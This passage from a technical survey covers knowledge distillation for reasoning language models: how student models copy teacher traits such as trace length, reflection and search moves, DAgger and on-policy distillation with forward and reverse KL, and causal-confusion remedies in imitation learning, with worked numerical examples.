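| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 59.2 | 59.2 | 63.9 |

Training on ten solutions brought out a lot of skill in the smaller Qwen models but almost none in DeepSeek-Math-7B. More extensive training raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score to 37.8%, so learning the format can't explain every gain from fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues also found that increasing the number of examples per dataset from ten to as many as 2,500 did not improve results further, and they suggest that the benefits of format level off quickly. However, the solutions came from the instruction-tuned version of the student. After ten examples, the student was already within four points of this teacher, so it had little left to learn from it. With a much stronger teacher, more examples might have helped.

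### Whether length follows difficulty

People spend longer on harder problems, and R1 tends to write longer traces for the problems that take people longer. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether R1's student models do the same. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to someone who copies how people walk in another city and forgets how to walk normally.

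They compared 14 models on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and intuitive judgements about causes. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote for a problem with the logarithm of the time people took to solve that problem. The average correlation was 0.64 for R1. For the six models distilled from R1, it fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after.

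After distillation, the students did a similar amount of thinking to the teacher overall, but they distributed it differently across problems. Within each task, the correlation between a student's trace lengths and R1's averaged 0.32, compared with 0.39 before distillation. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but there is no sign that the students had learned which problems need more thought.

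Hu, Peng and colleagues propose that each student multiplies its old response length by about 2.44, whatever the complexity of the problem. This can't be literally true of individual problems. If C_i is the length of the original response to problem i, then

$$\log(2.44\,C_i) = \log 2.44 + \log C_i$$

Multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves a correlation unchanged. If responses of 100, 200 and 400 tokens became 244, 488 and 976, they would correlate with human solving times exactly as well as before. Since the correlation fell, the students must have lengthened some responses by a larger factor than others. The figure of 2.44 comes from comparing average tokens per correct answer, so it is a poor guide to how much a student lengthens its response to any one problem.

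The student that Hu, Lu and colleagues trained doesn't fit a constant multiplier either.

| Test | Tokens before distillation | Tokens after distillation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 603 | 4,239 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 1,148 | 13,975 | 12.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 969 | 16,609 | 17.1 |

This student lengthened its responses most on the hardest test. The tests differ in difficulty far more than the syllogisms do, so both studies may be right. A student could write more for a competition problem than for an exercise and still write too much for some easy questions.

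Copying the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning to match it to a problem's difficulty resembles causal confusion, but it didn't make these students less accurate. Average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 85.7% before distillation to 90.0% afterwards, and accuracy on syllogisms rose from 83.9% to 96.4%. The main drawback was extra computation. Human solving time is an imperfect standard, because a problem that is slow for a person may be easy for a model. The researchers also counted the whole response before distillation but only the thinking afterwards, which could account for part of the change. The study is better evidence that students imitate inefficiently than that copying length leads them to wrong answers.

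### Reflection that never reaches an answer

In other cases, copied habits seem to prevent a student from solving the problem. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes distilled models that repeat themselves or keep reconsidering until they reach their length limit. One model was asked to describe a computer science degree without using the words "computer" or "science". It listed reasonable ideas, then kept writing "Alternatively" and "I should also consider" and never answered. Another did much the same when asked to translate a polite greeting from Chinese.

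One study compared two sets of training traces on several small models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose results were typical. One set was Sky-T1, a public collection distilled from the reasoning model QwQ. The other contained paths that led to the correct answer when ordinary language models searched for solutions step by step.

| Test | Before training | After QwQ's traces | After the search traces |
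|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.5 | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| MATH500 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 51.4 |
| AIME 2023 and 2024 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 15.0 |
| Blocksworld (planning moves of stacked blocks) | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| Following instructions in English | 76.2 | 31.6 | 76.6 |

Training on QwQ's traces did limited harm to the student's performance on mathematics but more than halved its score for following instructions. One possible explanation is that the student learned to write long deliberations without learning when a task needs them.

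The search traces also contained scripted reflection. Some steps began with a fixed statement that something was wrong and the model should think again. During the search, a program checked each answer and sent the models back to reflect when it was wrong, so the statement often followed a real mistake. Students trained on these traces improved, so scripted reflection isn't harmful in itself. But the comparison doesn't show that better-placed reflection caused the improvement, because the two collections also came from different models and differed in other ways.

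The worst cases of endless thinking came from a later stage of training. After SFT on the search traces, the Llama model failed to answer in the required form on 1.7% of English instructions and 1.8% of Blocksworld problems. Yin and colleagues then trained it on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimisation), and the failure rates rose to 90.9% and 93.6%. Adding the ordinary SFT loss to this stage, along with other changes, reduced them to 1.9% and 9.0%. In this experiment, continuing to imitate complete traces helped keep the model from rambling.

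Empty reflection is still the best candidate for causal confusion among these surface features. The student writes "Alternatively" without offering an alternative, and it fails at tasks it could do before. To confirm this, researchers would need to have the teacher, QwQ, continue the student's repetitive text. If QwQ stopped repeating and answered, then hesitant text would be prompting more hesitation in the student but not in its teacher. If QwQ also got stuck, the student might only have copied its teacher's fault.

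### Copying the shape of a search

A student can also learn the order in which its teacher tries, checks and abandons ideas. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represented each trace as a tree of partial solutions and recorded how the model moved around it. Each move was a calculation, a check of earlier work or a return to try something else. One of the tasks was the Game of 24, which involves making 24 from four numbers using arithmetic.

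One study compared Qwen2.5-14B and its student version with R1. A similarity of 1 would mean the same tree shape or the same pattern of moves.

| Similarity to R1 | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Tree shape, MATH500 | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| Tree shape, Game of 24 | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Pattern of moves, MATH500 | 0.771 | 0.878 |
| Pattern of moves, Game of 24 | 0.873 | 0.905 |

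Distillation brought the student closer to R1 on every measure, most clearly in its moves on MATH500. The smallest difference means little because a language model extracted the trees, and human checkers judged only about 80% of its MATH500 extractions correct.

The student explored, checked and backtracked more, but the share of its attempted solutions that were right did not improve. This imitation can still help, because more attempts can raise accuracy even if each is no better than before. If each attempt at a Game of 24 problem has an independent 30% chance of being right, a model that tries four times and recognises a correct result will solve the problem 76% of the time. Recognising a correct result is easy in this game because the model only has to check that the numbers make 24.

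R1 itself seems to benefit in this way. In the Game of 24, each of R1's attempts was about as likely to be right as one by DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built from, but R1 was more accurate overall because it tried more solutions and more varied ones. A student that copies this habit may therefore be copying a cause of its teacher's success.

The pattern of moves isn't sufficient on its own, however. Zeng and colleagues put examples of R1's traces in the prompts of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With more examples, both models' moves on MATH500 became more like R1's, but their accuracy didn't consistently improve. The similarity measures also ignore the content of each step, so a trace of sound algebra and a trace of nonsense can match perfectly.

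### Sentences the teacher would have written

To take account of what a student says as well as how it moves, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, compared the probabilities that different models gave to the same sentence. They let distilled models answer new problems from the 2024 AIME and GPQA Diamond. They then gave each response, sentence by sentence, to the teacher, the distilled student and the student as it was before distillation. For a sentence with n tokens, where p_k is the probability a model gives to token k, the model's score is

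$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

If the teacher's score is higher than the original student's by more than a set threshold, the sentence counts as coming from the teacher. If those two scores are similar but the distilled student's score differs, the sentence counts as a pattern the student already had, which distillation has usually strengthened.

On average, more than 70% of the sentences belonged to one of these two groups, so the students did not simply return to their old way of writing on new problems. For two students of R1, with seven and eight billion parameters, sentences from the teacher were more common in correct responses than in incorrect ones. Sentences reflecting old habits that distillation had strengthened were more common in incorrect responses, which suggests that distillation can also bring out unhelpful tendencies.

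This is better evidence of learning than a count of the word "wait", because each probability depends on the problem and everything written so far. But the averaging can hide a serious mistake. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.9, except one wrong number, which it gives 0.001. The sentence still scores 0.64. If the original student scored it at 0.5 and the threshold were 0.1, the sentence would count as coming from the teacher, even though the teacher would almost never have written that number.

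Problem difficulty could also explain the association with correct answers. When a problem is easy for the student, the student may both answer correctly and write text to which the teacher assigns high probability, without that text causing the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues partly tested the causal claim by changing the training data. For each question, they took several of the teacher's responses and chose the one with the most sentences to which the teacher assigned a much higher probability than the untrained student did. Across four combinations of teacher, student and dataset, this raised average accuracy on mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points over choosing a response at random. In the combination with the largest gain, the average rose from 56.2% to 58.7%. But choosing the longest response gave 57.9%, about two thirds of that gain. Choosing among responses of similar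 length would show how much the teacher's distinctive sentences add.

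## Training on the student's own attempts: DAgger and on-policy distillation

A fixed collection of traces shows how a teacher continues its own text, but not how it would continue the student's. Similarly, recordings of human drivers don't show what they would do in the situations a learner gets into. DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects this missing data by having the learner act and asking the expert what the learner should have done. The idea suits language models well because a teacher model can score any text a student writes.

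### How DAgger works

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger alongside the error bounds discussed earlier. It runs for a set number of rounds:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy.
2. Run the current policy on the task. In round i, the expert chooses each action with probability β_i, and the learner chooses it otherwise.
3. Record every state that the run reaches.
4. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
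5. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, including the data from earlier rounds.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the simplest version of DAgger, the expert chooses every action in the first round, so that round is ordinary behavioural cloning. In later rounds, the learner chooses every action and the expert only provides training labels.

The traffic light example shows why this weakens a nuisance correlate. A policy cloned from the 100-frame recording may learn to repeat its last action. When that policy drives in the second round, it brakes for all 100 frames, but the expert labels the last 40 "throttle" because the light is green.

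| Light | Previous action | Expert's answer | Frames after round 1 | Frames after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Brake | Brake | 60 | 120 |
| Green | Brake | Throttle | 1 | 41 |
| Green | Throttle | Throttle | 39 | 39 |

Repeating the last action was right in 99 of 100 frames but is now right in only 159 of 200. For a policy that gives repetition a probability of 0.99, the average loss per frame rises from 0.056 to 0.95. The policy that gives the correct action for the light a probability of 0.9 still has a loss of 0.105, so training now favours it.

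DAgger did not require anyone to identify the previous action as the misleading input. Because the learner relied on the previous action, it drove into states where that action no longer predicts the expert's. DAgger still needs the traffic light to be visible, and it covers only states that some learner reaches. For example, after two rounds, the dataset contains no frame in which the light is red and the previous action was the throttle.

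Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. Cloning did not improve with more demonstration laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the learner never fell off the track.

In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations didn't show how to get away from one. Policies trained with DAgger learned to do this. The learner's input included its own last six actions, but the experiment didn't test whether the cloned policy was also copying them.

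A handwriting test by Ross and colleagues is closer to language modelling. A program read words one letter at a time, using the image of each letter and its own guess at the previous letter, much as a student model reads its own earlier tokens. It identified 82% of letters correctly without the previous guess, 83.6% after training with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% after training on its own guesses.

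### Scoring the student's text

In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to distillation, which they described as imitation learning with an interactive expert. In their method, generalized knowledge distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't keep text from earlier rounds.

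The version now most common minimises a quantity called reverse KL. For a question q, a student p_θ and a teacher p_T, its loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where KL(p‖r) is the sum of p(a) log(p(a)/r(a)) over all possible next tokens a. Forward KL swaps the two distributions, so the teacher's probabilities do the weighting. SFT on text sampled from the teacher is an approximate way to minimise forward KL on the teacher's text.

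The direction matters when a student can't match its teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher gives two good openings a probability of 0.4995 each and a mistaken one 0.001. One student spreads its probability over both good openings but often uses the mistaken one, while another nearly always uses the same good opening.

| Student | Probabilities (good, good, mistaken) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
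| Spreads its probability | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Commits to one opening | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.76 | 0.68 |

Forward KL favours the student that covers everything the teacher might write, even though that student goes wrong a fifth of the time, while reverse KL favours the less varied student, which avoids what the teacher would not write.

Many implementations score only the token the student wrote, using log p_T − log p_θ as the reward. If the student writes 58 for 17 × 4 with probability 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the reward is about −6.4. The teacher also gives probabilities for what should follow the 58, while its own traces almost never show how to continue after such an error.

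Training on the student's own attempts can correct the misuse of "Wait" in the earlier multiplication example, where only about five of the student's 50 uses followed a wrong product. A teacher that checks the student's products would change the number in those five cases and repeat it in the other 45, so on the student's text "Wait" would no longer predict that the number should change. This works only if the teacher checks the products rather than taking "Wait" as a sign of an error.

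Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on small T5 models. On GSM8K, training only on the student's own solutions worked better than training on a fixed set of solutions or a mixture of the two. Averaged over students of different sizes, on-policy distillation improved arithmetic 1.9 times as much as the usual distillation methods did. Forward KL also did well on this task, so the benefit of the student's own text didn't depend on using reverse KL. All the students had already been through SFT, since a teacher can give little useful feedback on incoherent text.

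### Separating the text from the loss

Switching from SFT to on-policy distillation usually changes both which model generates the training text and the direction of the KL. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested all four combinations on mathematics, using a student with 0.6 billion parameters and teachers with four and eight billion.

| Who writes the text | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
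|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Close to SFT | Similar to offline reinforcement learning |
| Student | Close to DAgger | Usual on-policy distillation |

With the same number of training steps, training on the student's text raised average accuracy by 1.8 points overall, and by 3.55 points when the texts were up to 4,096 tokens long. Accumulating errors would explain the larger benefit on long texts. Reverse KL scored 2.45 points higher on average than forward KL.

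With reverse KL, however, the student's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero on long texts, and its answers often grew towards the length limit. This also made later reinforcement learning less reliable. During that stage, a student trained with reverse KL on its own text fell from about 45% to about 36% on MATH500, while one trained with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%.

Fixed traces also took less computation, because the researchers could generate them once and store the teacher's probabilities. In a comparison on short texts, students trained on the teacher's text reached 38% to 40% on MATH500 with much less computation than students trained on their own text. The advantage of on-policy training is therefore clearest when text is long and computing power is not the main constraint. According to Zhao and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have all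 used on-policy distillation.

### Learning from a teacher that fails

In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher can be useful even when it can't solve the training problems, which suggests that students don't learn mainly from its correct solutions. They paired each of two students with two teachers, only one of which had gone through extra reinforcement learning. They trained the students on either 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved or 7,000 that both had failed. The table shows the change in average score on six competition tests.

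| Student | Teacher | Both teachers solved | Both teachers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B (extra reinforcement learning) | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math (extra reinforcement learning) | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The students' results depended heavily on which teacher they learned from, but hardly on whether that teacher had solved the training problems. The "solved" and "failed" labels came from a single attempt per teacher, so the teachers could probably have solved some of the "failed" problems on another attempt. Even so, the students can't have been learning mostly from the teachers' correct answers.

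Yang and colleagues argue that students learn where to be uncertain about the next token. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. They rescaled the probabilities of the student, R1-Distill-1.5B, so that the entropy at each position matched JustRL-1.5B's. This kept the student's ranking of the tokens, so the only new information was where to be uncertain. Training on these rescaled probabilities still raised the student's score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 points from training on JustRL-1.5B's own probabilities.

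This experiment changes what the student learns from, so it is better evidence than a correlation. It also suggests that a student can learn more than how often to hesitate. Across ten pairs of student and teacher, the gain was larger when the two models' patterns of uncertainty differed more (rank correlation 0.98). The difference in their average uncertainty was only weakly correlated with the gain (0.20). But the ten pairs included only two students and were all tested on mathematics, so they can't establish a general rule.

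### Why a teacher's correct text can be hard to learn from

Training on the student's own text may also help because a teacher's solutions can be difficult for a small model to continue. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving a student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each of 1,000 correct solutions and having it finish the solution four times from each point. They call the average success rate prefix recovery.

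| Student | All solutions | Easier half | Harder half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0% | 94.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9% | 99.1% | 84.8% |

The smallest student failed more than half the time on the harder solutions, even though everything it had read was correct. SFT trains a student on every token of these solutions, including the parts it can't continue.

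The gap between the halves shrank from 46 points to 14 as the student grew. Some of this is expected because the smallest student's results defined the two groups and the easier half had little room to improve. A low recovery rate may also just mean that the problem is hard. Comparing it with the student's success rate after the same amount of its own correct working would help show whether the teacher's method is at fault.

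Li and colleagues also trained students with reverse KL, but the loss, as they define it, is computed on the recorded solutions rather than on text the student wrote. The smallest student gained the most, with 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics and 3.7 on programming. The four-billion-parameter student gained nothing on mathematics and 1.8 points on programming. The teacher's full probabilities may help a small student by showing which other continuations would also have been acceptable.

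Improving the reasoning in a solution can also make it less useful for training. *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, presented at ICML 2026, compares solutions that a stronger model wrote or refined with solutions that a small model wrote itself, keeping only the successful ones. Reward models, which score text for quality, scored the stronger model's solutions higher, but small models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek families learned more from their own.

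The stronger model had changed both the logic and the style, so the researchers also tested a method that corrected the logic but kept the small model's style. Students trained on these solutions matched or beat students trained on their own solutions. This is fairly good evidence that the change of style caused the harm, since these solutions also had corrected logic.

Learning another model's style can make a student worse at mathematics even when the training text contains little mathematics. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on a different model's replies to general chat questions. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice questions, but some became much worse at MATH500 and olympiad problems, which require long working. Removing the few mathematics questions from the chat data made no difference. Qwen models got worse even when the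 replies came from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so copying a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation.

The students still had the underlying skill. A small amount of training on chat replies that a student had written before the experiment usually restored most of its score, and starting its answer with some of its old text also helped. The researchers concluded that the students had picked up a style of reasoning that they were bad at using. Models trained on their own replies in the voice of a pirate lost little or nothing in mathematics, so an unusual voice is not enough to cause the harm. It more likely comes from unfamiliar habits of working, such as how a model lays out and checks its steps.

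### Rewriting an expert's solution

When no available model can solve a problem, a human expert's solution may be the only demonstration. Mendes and colleagues designed DAIL to turn such solutions into text that a student could have written. For reasoning models, the student proposes tokens one at a time, and a frozen copy of the student that is given the expert's solution checks each one. The copy keeps the token if it assigns it at least a set probability, and otherwise replaces it. The resulting text follows the expert's approach while keeping most of the student's usual way of writing.

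To discourage the student from learning any derivations that this copy forces towards a known result, DAIL uses another copy that sees only the main intermediate results and so tends to jump from one to the next. The loss at each token is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{results}})$$

where p_full is the copy with the full solution, p_results is the copy with only the results, and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, this simplifies to the student's average of log(p_results/p_full). A token to which both copies give a probability of 0.6 then contributes nothing. A token with 0.6 from the full solution and 0.1 from the results alone lowers the loss, so the student learns most from steps that the full solution makes more likely.

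Mendes and colleagues used DAIL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 past AIME problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts each, and Qwen3-8B on 669 olympiad proofs. They report gains of 10% to 25% in the chance of solving a problem in at least one of several attempts. Reinforcement learning on the same 417 problems reduced that chance, presumably because a model that never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. DAIL's advantage was largest when the model had many attempts, so the results are better evidence of a wider range of solutions than of reliable first answers. DAIL's training text is fixed in advance, so the student gets no feedback on new mistakes it makes as it changes during training.

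### Teachers that continue a mistake

DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do in every state the learner reaches. A driver knows what to do at a green light, but a teacher model may struggle with a flawed solution that it would never have written. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. The researchers selected 85 failed attempts at problems that the teacher solved at least half the time, and had the teacher continue each attempt from various points.

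The teacher was right 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 29% of the time after reading about seven eighths of a failed student attempt. The share of its continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When the student's attempt was successful, the teacher's accuracy stayed at 93% or more at every point, so the length of the text doesn't explain the drop. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the same contrast between failed and successful attempts.

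The teacher could still recognise mistakes. When the researchers asked it to list the errors in the student's text, between 73% and 81% of those it listed were real, and this share was nearly the same whether or not it could continue the text correctly. They didn't measure how many errors it missed. The teacher seems to treat the text before it as its own, like the fast-food chatbot that repeats its claim about cheeseburgers. A student that builds on its mistakes may therefore be imitating its teacher accurately. This would not count as causal confusion under the test proposed earlier, because the teacher follows the error too.

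The proposed remedy uses this ability to criticise. The teacher lists the errors in a failed attempt, and the student, given this criticism, rewrites everything after the last error. The teacher is also given the criticism when it scores the rewritten part, but the student trains on that part without it. This raised the average over six mathematics tests from 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.7%. Giving the student the correct answer without the criticism lowered the average by 5.9 points, to below that of ordinary on-policy distillation, probably because the student learned to state answers it had not derived.

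A teacher can also learn to handle a student's mistakes. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026), a teacher scored 48.5 points higher than its student when both started from scratch, but its lead was only 9.9 points when it had to continue the student's attempt from the 90% mark. Training the teacher on these partial attempts raised the lead to 35.2 points. Although the adapted teacher solved fewer problems from scratch, its student learned more.

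It is less clear which failed attempts are worth training on. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that a teacher can give good corrections when the student's text is fairly predictable to the teacher, because such text is still coherent. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats a long stretch of close agreement between teacher and student as a sign that the teacher has stopped correcting. Cutting attempts off at that point improved results and shortened training. These findings may be compatible, since the first concerns the predictability of a whole attempt and the second concerns agreement over a stretch of it, but they suggest different ways of selecting data.

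In the worst case, the student can match its teacher more closely while getting worse at the task. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained an already capable student only on problems that it failed. During training, the KL between student and teacher fell, but so did accuracy on new problems. This resembles a cloned policy whose prediction error falls as its driving gets worse, except that here the student trains on states from its own attempts. Hard problems are not always harmful, since Yang and colleagues' students improved on problems that their teachers had failed. The teachers whose students improved had extra reinforcement learning, which may have made them better guides even when they didn't reach the answer.

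### Agreement on failed attempts

In *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) measured how often teacher and student agree token by token on attempts that end in a wrong answer. The student, Qwen3-8B, wrote 1,024 solutions to mathematics problems, and the teacher, Qwen3-32B, scored every token. Ma counted the two models as agreeing on a token if the student's probability for it was between about 0.6 and 1.8 times the teacher's. Ma then repeated the measurement on problems that the teacher had solved in all four of its attempts.

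| Problems | Student's answer | Agreement, % of all tokens | Disagreement, % of all tokens | Share in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Correct | 24.6 | 1.6 | 94% |
| All | Wrong | 67.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| Teacher solved 4 of 4 | Correct | 79.4 | 4.7 | 94% |
| Teacher solved 4 of 4 | Wrong | 14.8 | 1.2 | 93% |

The 67.8% figure largely reflects how much of the text came from failed attempts. The student was right only 36% of the time, and its wrong solutions were longer. The teacher's accuracy on these problems was only 38%, so it often had no better answer. The more informative last column shows that the two models agreed on almost the same share of tokens whether the attempt succeeded or failed, even on problems that the teacher reliably solved.

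A teacher's average agreement with a failed attempt can be high even when the teacher detects the mistake. Suppose a student writes 58 for 17 × 4, then correctly adds 340 and 58 to get 398. Only the 58 is a new error, so the teacher's agreement might be very low there and high everywhere else. The average gives almost no indication of whether this has happened.

Knowing that the final answer was wrong doesn't identify the mistake either, because that fact applies equally to every token. Ma compared ordinary on-policy distillation with a version that ignored failed attempts and a version that contrasted failed attempts with successful ones. The three versions scored 76.2%, 75.2% and 77.0%, respectively, and neither change consistently reduced agreement on failed attempts. With only two runs of each, the small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Ma suggests finding the mistake by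 checking individual steps, by having the teacher continue from different points, or by locating where successful and failed attempts at the same problem diverge.

### Wording in the training signal

Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities also rewards it for sounding like the teacher. Suppose the student gives "So" a probability of 0.8, while the teacher prefers "Therefore" and gives "So" only 0.05. If the student writes "So", the reward for that token is about −2.8. Ten such tokens add up to about −28, more than four times the penalty for writing 58 in the earlier example.

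Real training signals show the same imbalance. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that differences in wording and formatting receive large weights even when the student expresses the same mathematical idea. *RLCSD* (2026) found that connectives and structural tokens dominated the largest differences when the teacher was an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and warns that this can reduce distillation to stylistic mimicry. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) caps each token's contribution to the loss because stylistic words otherwise contribute too much.

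DAgger runs the learner, which exposes inputs that no longer predict what the expert does, such as the previous action at a green light. Even with a perfect expert, it would not stop a student from copying wording that doesn't help to solve the problem. A teacher that often writes "Therefore" will also give it a high probability when scoring the student's text, because the word is part of the behaviour being demonstrated. On-policy distillation can correct a student that has learned the wrong cues for when its teacher would write "Wait", but the teacher's probabilities alone don't show which of its tendencies help to solve the problem.

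## Targeted interventions that identify and remove a misleading feature

DAgger can weaken a misleading input without anyone knowing which input it is, but it may need very many expert answers. De Haan and colleagues proposed the more direct remedy of finding which inputs the expert responds to and hiding the rest from the policy. Their method trains a policy for every possible choice of inputs, then uses a few interventions to choose among them.

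### One network for every choice of inputs

Suppose the observation X consists of n separate features. A mask G is a list of n ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a feature and 0 hides it. There are 2ⁿ masks, and each is a hypothesis about which features cause the expert's action. Training 2ⁿ networks would be impractical, so a single network learns all the candidate policies:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

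The operation ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask, so hidden features become zero. The network also receives the mask G, which lets it distinguish a hidden feature from one whose actual value is zero. Training draws a random mask for each example and adjusts the network to reduce the ordinary cloning loss.

The method can then search for the right mask in two ways. If rewards can be measured, it runs one candidate for a whole episode, records the total reward (the return), and repeats this with other masks. Thirty features would give over a billion masks, too many to score separately, so the method fits a linear formula to the returns, ⟨w, G⟩ + b, with one weight per feature. It draws later masks with probability proportional to exp⟨w, G⟩, so masks that keep features associated with high returns come up more often. At the end, it keeps the most probable mask.

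If an expert is available instead, the method runs a mixture of all the candidates and looks for states where they disagree. It measures disagreement as

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_G(X)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mix}}(X)\big)\right]$$

where π_mix is the average of the candidates. The expert says what it would do in the states with the highest values, and the masks whose policies best predict those answers get the highest scores.

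### An example with three features

Suppose a driving policy can see whether a pedestrian is ahead, whether the brake light is on and whether the radio is on, so there are eight possible masks over these features. Every candidate that sees the brake light has learned to brake only when the light is on. Candidates that see pedestrians but not the brake light have learned to brake for pedestrians, and candidates that see neither never brake. Each candidate then drives past ten pedestrians, starting with the light off, and earns a point each time it stops.

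| Pedestrian | Brake light | Radio | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Hidden | Visible or hidden | 10 |
| Visible | Visible | Visible or hidden | 0 |
| Hidden | Visible | Visible or hidden | 0 |
| Hidden | Hidden | Visible or hidden | 0 |

Fitting the linear formula to all eight returns gives a weight of 5 for the pedestrian, −5 for the brake light and 0 for the radio. The search therefore keeps the pedestrian and hides the light. Hiding the radio would not help, because a candidate drives equally well with or without it as an input.

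When an expert is available, it can be asked about the situations where the candidates disagree most. When the road is clear and the light is on, four of the eight brake, so D is 0.69. When a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, two of the eight brake, so D is 0.56. The expert doesn't brake in the first situation, which rules out every candidate that relies on the light. It brakes in the second, which rules out those that never brake. Two answers are enough here because they are only used to choose among existing policies, whereas DAgger uses the expert's answers to train a new one.

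### How well the search worked

De Haan and colleagues tested the search on the five tasks to which they had added the previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, scoring candidates by their returns closed most of the gap between the confounded and original policies within tens of episodes. The search also found the correct mask, which kept the true causes and hid the previous action.

They compared this with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy by trial and error to behave in ways a classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. GAIL learned about equally well with and without the extra input, so causal confusion did not seem to affect it. But it needed about 1,500 episodes to match the mask search on Hopper.

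The expert-query version earned higher rewards than DAgger with far fewer queries. To reach similar rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The same masked network did worse with every feature visible than with either form of search, so most of the benefit came from choosing a mask rather than from training with random masks.

The Atari games were harder because a screen image isn't a list of features. The researchers first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and encourages each number to represent something different. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Scoring by returns then worked as well as removing the previous action by hand in Pong and UpNDown, and helped in Enduro. In Pong, changing the numbers the search had labelled as nuisances altered the digit showing the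 previous action but not the ball or paddles.

Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. For example, a policy could choose the same action as an expert Pong player in nearly every frame and still miss the ball.

They also tested entangled features by rotating MountainCar's three inputs so that each one combined the car's position, its velocity and the previous action. No mask could then remove the previous action without also removing information that the policy needed. After 30 episodes, the score was −145, compared with −137 for the separate features. After 20 expert queries, it was −165, compared with −140.

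### Removing a known nuisance

Wen and colleagues avoid the search by assuming that the misleading feature is the previous action, which is often true for policies that take past observations as input. Their method needs only recorded demonstrations. An encoder E turns recent observations into features e_t, and a decoder F predicts the next action from them. A third network, the adversary D, learns to predict the previous action from e_t, while E learns to make that prediction difficult.

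Removing everything about the previous action would be a mistake, because the next action is usually the same. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the expert's current action a_t. In slightly simplified form, their objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(F(e_t), a_t)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) - \alpha\,\ell\big(D(e_t,a_t), a_{t-1}\big)$$

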